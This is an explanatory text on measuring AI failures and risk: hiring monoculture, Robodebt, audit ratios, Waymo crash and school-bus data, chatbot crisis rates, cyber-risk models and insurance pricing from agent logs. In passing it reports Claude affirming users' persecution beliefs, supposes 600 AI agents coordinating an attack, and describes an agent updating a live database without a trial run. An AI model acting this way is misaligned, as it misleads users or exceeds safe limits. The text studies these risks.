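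In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that sharing one algorithm can also make hiring worse for the companies. In their model, two firms take turns in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate left on its list. In an invented example, there are three candidates, one excellent and two equally ordinary. Each firm's own staff independently rank the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 25% and third 15%. A vendor's algorithm is slightly better, at 63%, 25% and 12%, but it gives both firms the same list.

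| Who ranks the candidates | Each firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate | Chance that neither firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at both firms | 44.5% and 44.5% | 11% |
| The algorithm at one firm, staff at the other | 46.6% and 43.4% | 10% |
| The algorithm at both firms | 44.0% and 44.0% | 12% |

When two firms are hiring, each improves its chances of a good hire by buying the algorithm, whether or not the other does. But if both buy it, each does worse than if both had relied on their staff, because the second firm to hire uses the same ranking and repeats the first firm's mistake. With a separate ranking, it might have spotted a candidate the first firm overlooked.

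Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such cases exist under fairly general conditions, but they don't show that the loss is large. The loss in this example is one percentage point. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in another model of hiring and concludes that overall welfare in that model doesn't seem to be at grave risk.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, sharing an algorithm across firms changes who ends up without a job, but not how many people do. This is a good reason not to equate rejection by every firm with extra unemployment. The argument doesn't apply to speech recognition or medical diagnosis, where a system's failure to serve one person doesn't free a place for someone else.

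Toups and colleagues measured homogeneity in nine commercial systems that recognised spoken commands, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. They compared how often all three systems for a task failed on the same item with how often this would happen if the systems failed independently. On one set of recordings, the three error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If failures were independent, all three systems would fail on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they did so on 12.9%. Shared failures were more common than expected by chance in all 11 datasets.

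Some of this excess comes from items that are hard for any system, such as a noisy recording. Toups and colleagues accept this, but calculate that difficulty could explain the whole pattern only if about a quarter of the items were roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average. The effect on a person whom every system fails is the same whatever the cause.

Improving one system did little for people whom all three systems had failed. When a system became more accurate from one year to the next, items that both of its rivals had also got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed, but only about 10% of those it did fix. In one case, Amazon's text system corrected 78 failures shared by all three systems and introduced 78 new ones.

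Human experts can share mistakes as much as models do. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists made the same mistakes more often, relative to chance, than two models did. But the models' shared mistakes varied with skin tone. They were 8.2 percentage points more common than chance would predict for the darkest skin and 1.5 points less common for the lightest. The dermatologists' shared mistakes showed no significant difference by skin tone.

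### Blanket rejection in hiring

Bommasani and colleagues looked for the same pattern among real job applicants. Their data came from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants by having them play online games, and covered about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. The average rejection rate was about 42%, so if the decisions had been independent, only about 3% would have been rejected all four times. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected every time.

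In an earlier experiment, researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. These companies, by contrast, did not all rely on one vendor. Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the results and found that blanket rejections were about as common as they would be if each company had decided independently.

Applying more widely could have helped these applicants. The researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52. In a simulation of wider applications, people needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. The researchers did not measure how well anyone would have done the job, so the study can't show how many of the rejections were mistakes.

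Language models could spread the problem beyond one vendor's customers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same errors. It warns that this could shut out job applicants and cause models to overrate other models they grade.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten models from ten companies on artificial pairs of applicants for the same job. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine models chose the rival more than half the time. The raw models excluded 5.6% of applicants. After post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, they excluded 17.3%, including 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones.

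Most of the overall rise probably reflects agreement about who was better suited to the job. Post-trained models gave more weight to skills, degrees and past job titles. Because one applicant in every pair is rejected, ten perfect judges would exclude half of all applicants by this measure. The gap between age groups is harder to justify, since the profiles differed only in names and graduation dates.

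### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials handled complaints for years without acting on the fault that caused them. Robodebt was a simple automated calculation without machine learning. The official inquiry's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, traces it to a 2015 budget measure to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights.

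This is wrong for anyone whose earnings vary. A person who earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, has earned $26,000. The calculation spreads this evenly over the year, at $1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have $13,000 of undeclared earnings from the months on benefits, when they truthfully reported none.

People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In 2017, the tribunal found that the debts were not legally enforceable because the method used to calculate them was unreliable. That reasoning applied to everyone whose debt was based on averaged income. But according to the inquiry's report, as quoted by The Canberra Times, the Department of Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and went on averaging incomes. It did not appeal the decisions. An appeal to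 the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases and their number public.

At the inquiry's hearings, the manager of the department's appeals branch admitted that she had not read a key 2017 ruling. She explained that the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year and her branch couldn't read them all (The New Daily, 2023). Without reading every decision, a clerk could have recorded the method behind each disputed debt and whether the tribunal upheld the debt. That record could have shown that the tribunal kept deciding against averaging.

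A tally would have helped only if someone had been willing to act on it, and the inquiry found that the lack of an appeal had shielded the government from bad publicity. According to a passage quoted by The New Daily (2023), the inquiry also concluded that the scheme would probably have ended if the responsible minister had promptly sought legal advice in early 2017. The government kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019. Several of the inquiry's 57 recommendations are meant to stop officials from ignoring such rulings again.

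### What an overall ratio can hide

In Robodebt, officials settled cases without looking at the pattern. An assessor who looks only at overall figures can make the opposite mistake. Imagine a company that uses one screening tool for warehouse and office jobs:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Group B's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 400 of 500 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
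| Office jobs | 100 of 500 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 |
| All jobs | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 510 of 1,000 (51%) | 1.00 |

Group B has a lower pass rate than group A for each kind of job, but a slightly higher pass rate overall, because more of its members apply for the warehouse jobs, which are easier to get. This reversal is called *Simpson's paradox*. If the tool had passed group B's applicants at group A's rate for each job, 680 of them would have passed instead of 510.

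The pymetrics data show a milder form of this problem. Across all positions, the tools recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues then analysed each position separately and found that the tools had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The company had tried to remove bias from each model and had reported no problem in its own pooled analysis. New York's guidance for Local Law 144 appears to call for merging data across positions and even employers, so an audit that follows it could also miss adverse impact in individual positions.

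Comparing applicants by race and by sex separately can also hide a disparity that affects a smaller group. If a tool selects 60% of Black men, White men and White women but only 40% of Black women, and each group has 100 applicants, then it selects 50% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants, and likewise 50% of women and 60% of men. Both comparisons give a ratio of 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for Black women is 0.67. Local Law 144 requires ratios for combinations of race and sex but not for age, the trait most closely linked to exclusion in Bone and colleagues' experiment.

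When an audit divides people into ever smaller groups, some groups will have poor ratios by chance. Bommasani and colleagues found that 17.6% of the positions they tested appeared to have an adverse impact on Black applicants, but this fell to 10.6% after they corrected for the number of positions tested. They excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race, because these were too small. An auditor can reduce the problem by choosing the groups in advance, starting with those a wrong decision would harm most.

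A tool can have a perfect ratio for every group and still misjudge individual people. A tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in a large sample, but it would reject many people who were right for the job. A poor ratio also doesn't show which individual decisions were wrong. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that, in positions with adverse impact, the tool would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants if it had recommended them at the same rate as applications from the most selected group, but they can't identify which applications those were.

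## Failure rates and incidents of systems in use

Once a system is in use, its operator can count real failures. Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how much people used the system. Driverless cars have the best figures of this kind, because US companies must report their crashes to the government and know how far their cars have driven.

### Miles without a death

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. The human rate in their calculation was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car causes deaths at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile, its chance of covering $m$ miles without a death is $e^{-\lambda m}$. A clean record is convincing at the 95% level once a car as dangerous as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

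$$e^{-\lambda m} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

This is the rule of three applied to miles instead of audited decisions. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article on the study, gives the same distance. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive it.

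Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, since it has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers would take around 5 billion miles with average luck, because its 43 deaths would have to be clearly distinguishable from the 54 expected with human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release.

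Their calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage, and that neither the car nor the roads change. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, a researcher objects to the first assumption because nobody would develop a car without precautions that justify some confidence in advance. The researcher prefers to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence, but still defends the simple calculation as a check on exaggerated claims, since many of them fail even if every mile counts. The second assumption does not hold in practice, because a company changes the car's software many times over such a distance, and the early miles are driven with older versions.

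### Waymo's crash rates

One company has now driven almost that far, mostly while carrying customers. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi business, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. At the human rate of 1.09, about three deaths would be expected over that distance. Waymo considers this too few miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone, so it groups them with serious injuries and also compares more frequent kinds of crash:

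| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the 95% interval for that reduction is about 85% to 99%. For injuries of any kind, the counts are about 183 and 1,024, and the interval is 79% to 85%. Chance can't explain gaps this large, so any serious doubt must be about the comparison itself.

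### The human benchmark

Waymo takes its data on human drivers' crashes from police reports in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that police reports miss 32% of crashes with injuries, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to compensate. This correction is uncertain, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

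The benchmark has a larger effect on comparisons between cities. Waymo's injury rate is nearly the same in Los Angeles (0.86 per million miles) and Atlanta (0.81), but its reported reduction is 65% in Los Angeles and 87% in Atlanta. Most of that difference comes from the benchmark rates for human drivers, which are 2.49 in Los Angeles and 6.44 in Atlanta.

Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the human crash rate must also count vehicles rather than crashes. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Dividing US crashes by US miles would give 1.9 per million miles instead of 3.3, making human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

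Averages for human drivers also include drunk drivers and old cars. The age of the cars seems to make little difference. In a study of 25 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for recent models. Adjusting for drunk driving is harder, because nobody has good figures for how far sober people drive.

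Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted in thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, objected that Waymo had covered only about 0.004% of the distance Americans drive in a year. That share matters little, because the precision of the result depends on how many crashes the sample contains, just as a poll's precision depends on how many people it surveys. A better objection is that Waymo's cars sometimes travel with nobody inside to injure. Waymo answers that it also counts injuries outside its cars and that airbags deploy in empty cars too. The airbag comparisons show similar reductions.

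Waymo leaves a crash out of the most serious category until it has obtained the police report. That category has only three crashes, so two late additions would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%. The comparison also covers only surface streets, so the 82% figure can't be extended to freeways. According to two NHTSA notices, Waymo recalled software in 2026 that might drive into standing water on faster roads, and software that might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed.

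### Stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and holding out its stop arm. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a news report from Atlanta about a Waymo car that stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only that incident, but the agency thought there had probably been others because Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week.

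NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of the cause. The cars had a long-standing feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August changed how they predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. All 3,067 vehicles capable of driverless operation received the faulty software.

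Crash rates could not have exposed the fault that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses with the stop arm out, because none of the cars hit anyone. Waymo's engineers found it in October, when they investigated a rise in the rate of these passes and identified the cause by examining the events. Waymo updated every car between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. In the statement announcing the recall, quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's safety chief said the company had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That could be true even though the cars were breaking a law that protects children.

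It is hard to say how common the fault was, because neither Waymo's recall report nor NHTSA's file gives the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered. The recall report lists 12 traffic citations. A letter from Austin's school district, cited in a message to Waymo by Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, documents 19 violations in that city alone. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) adds six in Atlanta. Waymo's cars drove roughly 16 million miles in the two months after the release reached most of them, so even 25 violations would be fewer than two per million miles. But most miles have no stopped school bus, so this rate doesn't show how often the cars failed when they met one. The 25 violations would be 1% of encounters if the cars met 2,500 stopped buses in that time, and 10% if they met 250.

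The November update didn't end the violations. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, describes one on a January morning in Austin. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A count of violations would include this one alongside those from the autumn, although this time a person made the mistake and the software had been right to stop. Five human drivers illegally passed the same bus during that stop, which suggests that a fair comparison might not favour people.

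On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

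### How many chatbot users show signs of crisis

Chatbot companies know how many messages they handle, but nothing like a police report tells them which conversations ended badly. They rely mostly on what people type. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of three problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the shares into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users:

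| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs. The columns also differ slightly in what they count. The message figure for suicide includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, while the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent.

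OpenAI calls these initial estimates and gives no margin of error. It says its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and for conditions this rare, false alarms could make up most of the total.

A weekly share also does not determine the yearly share. If the 0.07% of users who show signs of psychosis or mania in a week are the same people every week, the yearly share is also 0.07%. If each week's cases were independent of the last, about 3.6% of users would show such signs at least once in a year. The true figure presumably lies somewhere between these two, which differ by a factor of about 50.

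These figures describe people in distress, not failures of ChatGPT. Some of its users would have these symptoms even if it didn't exist. A failure would be a harmful reply to one of them, and OpenAI doesn't report how often that happens. OpenAI estimates that an update reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% in conversations about psychosis and similar problems, but doesn't give the rate before or after. If the old rate was 10%, and each of the 560,000 people received one reply, the number who received a bad reply fell from 56,000 to 19,600. If the old rate was 1%, it fell from 5,600 to 1,960.

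OpenAI also tested the new model on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about mental health. An automated grader judged 92% of the replies acceptable, up from 27% for the previous version, but OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests don't represent ordinary use. Clinicians who rated the same replies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so the right answer is sometimes in dispute.

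OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million. If the shares haven't changed, user growth alone has raised the weekly totals to about 630,000 and 1.35 million. OpenAI has said that its methods will change and that later measurements may not be comparable.

### Conversations that could mislead the user

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, comes closer to counting failures because it also rates what the chatbot does. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or take actions they would regret. In one pattern, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or government agencies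 were persecuting them. In another, it wrote romantic messages that people apparently sent word for word.

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". It rated the potential for distorted beliefs as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%), and signs of an action the user regretted, or something similar, in 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%). Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

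The intervals are narrow because the sample is huge, but they reflect only sampling error. The larger uncertainty is in the grading. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale this is a weak check on the severe cases. A grader that rated every severe conversation "moderate", or every moderate one "severe", would still pass. The screening step also dropped about a tenth of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating on anything the study measured. People who come to regret following Claude's advice may never return to mention it, so Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual harm are probably too low.

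The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems. The figure was less than 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of use. If programmers moved to a separate product, the overall rate would rise without any change in Claude's behaviour.

User approval was a misleading indicator of risk. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. The share of these conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of person who submits a rating had changed.

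OpenAI's 0.07% and this study's 0.076% measure different things, so nobody can use them to compare ChatGPT with Claude. OpenAI's figure is the share of users who showed symptoms in a given week, while this study's is a share of conversations and also takes into account the chatbot's part in them.

### Incident databases

Where no company publishes a rate, people often turn to incident databases, which collect reports of harm involving AI, largely from the news. The number of reports in a year is roughly

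$$R = N \times r \times q$$

where $N$ is the number of uses, $r$ the rate of harmful failures per use and $q$ the share of those failures that someone reports and the database accepts. A database gives only $R$. Suppose reports double from 100 to 200 while use grows fourfold. If the reported share hasn't changed, the failure rate has halved. If journalists have also become twice as likely to cover such stories, it has fallen to a quarter. Waymo makes the same point about its own crashes, which will become more numerous as it drives more miles even if each mile becomes safer.

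The share of incidents that gets reported can be very small, and it depends on who is watching. NHTSA's first file on the school buses contained one incident, which came from the news. Austin's schools documented many more, partly because their buses had cameras. Companies' compulsory crash reports don't fill this gap, because they don't cover a car that passes a bus without hitting anything. News reports also favour sudden events with an identifiable victim. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied disadvantaged many Black patients without producing any single event that a journalist would have noticed.

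An incident database is good evidence that a kind of failure can happen, and its entries can help engineers understand the causes. It can also refute a claim that failures are very rare. If a company says its system fails at most once in 100 million uses, and 30 confirmed failures turn up after 200 million uses, the claim is wrong however many other failures went unreported. An absence of reports would not confirm the claim, because failures can go unreported.

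The number of incidents also may not show how many AI systems failed together. Suppose 600 of a company's 1,000 AI agents coordinate an attack on another company's computers. An incident database might record this as one incident, even though 600 agents misbehaved. The number of incidents is a better guide to how often such attacks happen, while the number of agents involved is a better guide to how large an attack can become.

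## Risk models that turn evidence into expected harm

Incident reports and failure rates describe harm that has already happened. A developer deciding whether to release a more capable model has to estimate future harm, often with little evidence except test scores. Suppose the new model solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking test and its predecessor solved 30%. The damage from cyberattacks won't necessarily double, because it also depends on how many criminals use the model, how often they attack, where their attacks usually fail and how much a successful attack costs the victim. If most attacks fail at a step the model can't help with, the damage may barely change.

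A *risk model* sets out the steps that lead from a system's abilities or failures to harm, and puts a number on each. For criminals who misuse an AI system, the simplest version multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{expected annual damage} = \text{attempts per year} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

With 100 attempts a year, a 2% chance of success and $1 million in damage per success, the expected damage is $2 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the expected damage rises to 200 × 4% × $1 million, or $8 million.

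### Ranges instead of single numbers

In practice, nobody knows these quantities exactly. Say analysts are 90% sure that each one lies within a factor of two of their middle estimate. The three lowest values multiply to $250,000 and the three highest to $16 million, but all three are unlikely to be at the same extreme by chance. *Monte Carlo simulation* takes this into account. A computer draws one value at random for each quantity, multiplies them, records the result and repeats the process thousands of times. The results form a range:

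| | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 50 to 200 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 1% to 4% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $0.5 million to $2 million |
| Expected annual damage, if the three quantities are independent | $2 million | $0.6 million to $6.6 million |
| Expected annual damage, if they rise and fall together | $2 million | $0.25 million to $16 million |

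These ranges assume that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Even in the independent case, the top of the range is 11 times the bottom. Knowing the exact damage per success would narrow the range only to $0.75 million to $5.3 million, because the other two quantities would still be uncertain.

Analysts can be less uncertain about AI's effect than about total expected harm. If they were certain that AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the independent range would become $2.4 million to $27 million. This overlaps with the range without AI, even though expected harm in every draw is four times as high with AI as without it. Analysts should therefore compare the two cases draw by draw.

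The ranges also exclude random variation from year to year. Even if all three middle estimates were exactly right, a given year would have a 13% chance of no successful attacks and a 14% chance of four or more.

### SaferAI's six steps

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) develop this kind of calculation into a six-step method. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, and first tried the method on cyberattacks.

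They began by choosing scenarios. Combining types of attacker, victim and attack gave 560 possibilities, far too many to model. They kept combinations that seemed common from past incidents, dropped implausible ones (such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets) and looked for some that AI might make newly possible.

In the second step, they split each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, each attacker's attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Separating the first two lets them distinguish AI that attracts new criminals from AI that helps existing ones work faster. They then split the chance of success into a chance for each step of the attack. If an attack has three steps, with chances of 50%, 20% and 20%, it succeeds 2% of the time. Raising the last two chances to 28% would nearly double that, to 3.9%. If attackers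 can try two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19% (1 − 0.9²). Experts find narrow steps easier to judge, but a list of specific steps will miss some routes that real attackers could take.

The third step is to set a baseline, the risk if attackers had no AI. The team bases it on historical rates, case studies and incident reports, and has an expert review every model.

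In the fourth step, the team selects *key risk indicators*, its term for measurements of an AI system that serve as indirect evidence about quantities in the risk model. These could include incident reports or *uplift studies*, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Murray and colleagues used benchmarks because they are cheap and anyone can repeat them on each new model. They chose Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking contests, and BountyBench, which uses real vulnerabilities from programmes that reward people for reporting them. They required tests on which leading models were still far from a perfect score, because once models solve every task, a more capable model can't score higher and its estimated risk can't rise.

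The fifth step is to estimate AI's *uplift*, the change it makes to each quantity. The team uses *expert elicitation*, a structured way of collecting experts' estimates. They show experts a benchmark task and ask what the quantity would be if attackers had an AI model that could reliably solve this task but nothing harder. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve from test score to risk. For each task, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the two limits. They answer alone, discuss the results as a group, and can then revise their answers. A single risk model can take them up to a month of part-time work, so SaferAI also has a language model answer as five invented security specialists and averages the answers.

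Finally, the SaferAI team arranges the quantities in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which events influence which, with probabilities attached, and combines them by Monte Carlo simulation. Each draw takes all its values from the same expert, so if an expert is consistently pessimistic, the draw preserves that pattern. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also uses Bayesian networks, with the aim of setting limits on acceptable risk.

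These draws represent uncertainty about the quantities, not random variation from year to year. They can support a claim such as "we are 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion". Calculating the probability that actual damage in a given year will exceed some amount would take a second layer of random draws, which Murray and colleagues list as a possible extension.

### Nine models of cyber risk

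*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, including ransomware attacks and infrastructure disruption. In seven of the nine, estimated damage was higher with the leading AI systems of the time than without AI. It was higher still when AI was assumed to do every task in both benchmarks reliably. AI did not consistently favour either amateur or highly skilled attackers, and all four quantities contributed to the increase. Testing only whether AI helps an attack succeed would therefore miss part of the risk, because AI may also change how many attacks people launch and how much damage each one does.

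Nine security experts estimated AI's effect for one of the scenarios. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. Their disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable future systems.

The language model's estimates of probabilities were close to the experts'. Its estimates of the other quantities were often much lower, and so was its estimate of total risk. It also gave narrower ranges, although SaferAI had told it that it had been overconfident in the past. Since the human panel covered only one scenario, the estimates of AI's effect in the other eight come from the language model, and one expert checked them for implausible values. A low estimate produced this way gives a developer little reassurance, and Murray and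 colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

### Checks without a known answer

The most direct way to validate a risk model is to compare the harm it predicts with the harm that follows, but there is little data on harm attributable to AI. SaferAI has therefore used other checks. In one, it falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario and asked an expert to review them, warning him that some might be false. He questioned all three, which Murray and colleagues take as evidence that their review process works.

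Two of his three objections were mild, however. The team had raised one estimate from 50% to 85%, which he called "probably a little high", suggesting 60% instead. If every step of a five-step attack had a similar error, the estimated chance of success would be 44% instead of 8%. The original 50% estimate was also uncertain, with a range of 20% to 90%, and the team warned that the source material for all three original estimates was weak.

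SaferAI also checked whether the language model's estimates were consistent. They rose with the difficulty of the benchmark task, changed sensibly when the team varied the attacker's skill or the victim's defences, and followed the trend of one of two groups of human experts. For the same AI system, estimates based on the two benchmarks differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. These results show that the estimates aren't arbitrary, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

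Events could contradict some of the models' predictions. One model predicts a large rise in a type of ransomware attack once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and the team thinks security companies would notice a rise that large. If a model predicted ten times the usual damage and the yearly figures didn't change, that would be strong evidence against the model. A rise would be harder to interpret, because AI systems and criminal behaviour are both changing quickly and it could have other causes. The team hopes to publish predictions before uplift studies, which would give a cleaner comparison for at least some of the steps in the models.

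For biological weapons, the main evidence is that attacks have been rare. By the rule of three, 30 years without a given kind of attack would put an upper limit on its rate of about one every ten years, provided conditions stayed the same. That is a loose limit for such a severe harm, and new AI abilities might change the conditions.

A second model built by other people would also help. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by Halstead and Righetti (2025) at the research organisation GovAI, presents a model that divides the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. Halstead and Righetti note that few published models explain how AI's cyber abilities might lead to harm. If two such models covered the same scenario and gave very different totals, analysts could look for the quantity that caused the difference.

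### Pricing an agent's work from its logs

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) start from records of what AI agents did. They want insurers to be able to price the losses that agents cause. They estimate the risk separately for each task and customer, because the same action could be harmless in a test environment and ruinous on a bank's live records.

The method applies fixed rules to the agent's log. It scores each action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain the outcome is, when it occurs, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss. The score for how hard the action is to undo multiplies the others, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The score for the whole task is a weighted average, with 60% from the average score of all actions and 40% from the average score of the worst ones.

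In one worked example, an agent repairs the way a program handles dates and then updates a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions changed nothing. The database update, which it made without a trial run, scored 0.621, and the whole task scored 0.290. A formula converts this into a probability of loss:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(6 \times 0.290 - 3)}} \approx 0.22$$

With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. After adding administrative costs and a charge for especially bad outcomes, Xu and colleagues arrive at a premium of $12,324. That figure is far more precise than its inputs justify, because the 6 and the 3 in the formula are default settings. Changing the 3 to a 2 would raise the probability to 44% and nearly double the expected loss.

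The same log can also help audit the individual action. In the example, the database update pushed the estimated probability of loss above a limit of 15%, so the system could have stopped it and asked for review before any records changed. An accurate premium only determines who pays for losses and doesn't prevent them. On 1,000 logs of real coding work, Xu and colleagues estimated that intervening in 18.8% of tasks would cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. Those losses come from their own pricing rules, so the 72% is a prediction rather than a measured saving.

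To check the rules, an expert reviewed suggested labels for 300 of the logs and accepted 295 of them unchanged. Separately, the reviewed risk category matched the rule's 92.7% of the time. The reviewer saw the suggested labels first, which makes agreement more likely. The reviewer fully accepted the reasoning behind the estimated loss in only 53.7% of cases and partially accepted it in the rest. The 300 logs included every high-risk log but only a selection of the others, so 92.7% doesn't estimate agreement over all agent work.

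For simulated customers, Xu and colleagues found that pricing by product alone missed the true expected loss by $17,700 on average, while pricing by log missed it by $569. But they generated the logs from the same hidden failure probabilities that determined the losses, so the answer was partly built into the data. The risk score did much worse on 5,000 real coding logs. Given one failed task and one successful task, it would score the failed one higher about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

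Xu and colleagues drew their loss amounts from public incidents because there is no history of settled insurance claims for AI agents yet. They say their results can help compare policies but not set final prices. They also limit the method to agents with a defined role and restricted permissions, because a general-purpose agent has no set of comparable past tasks from which to estimate its losses.

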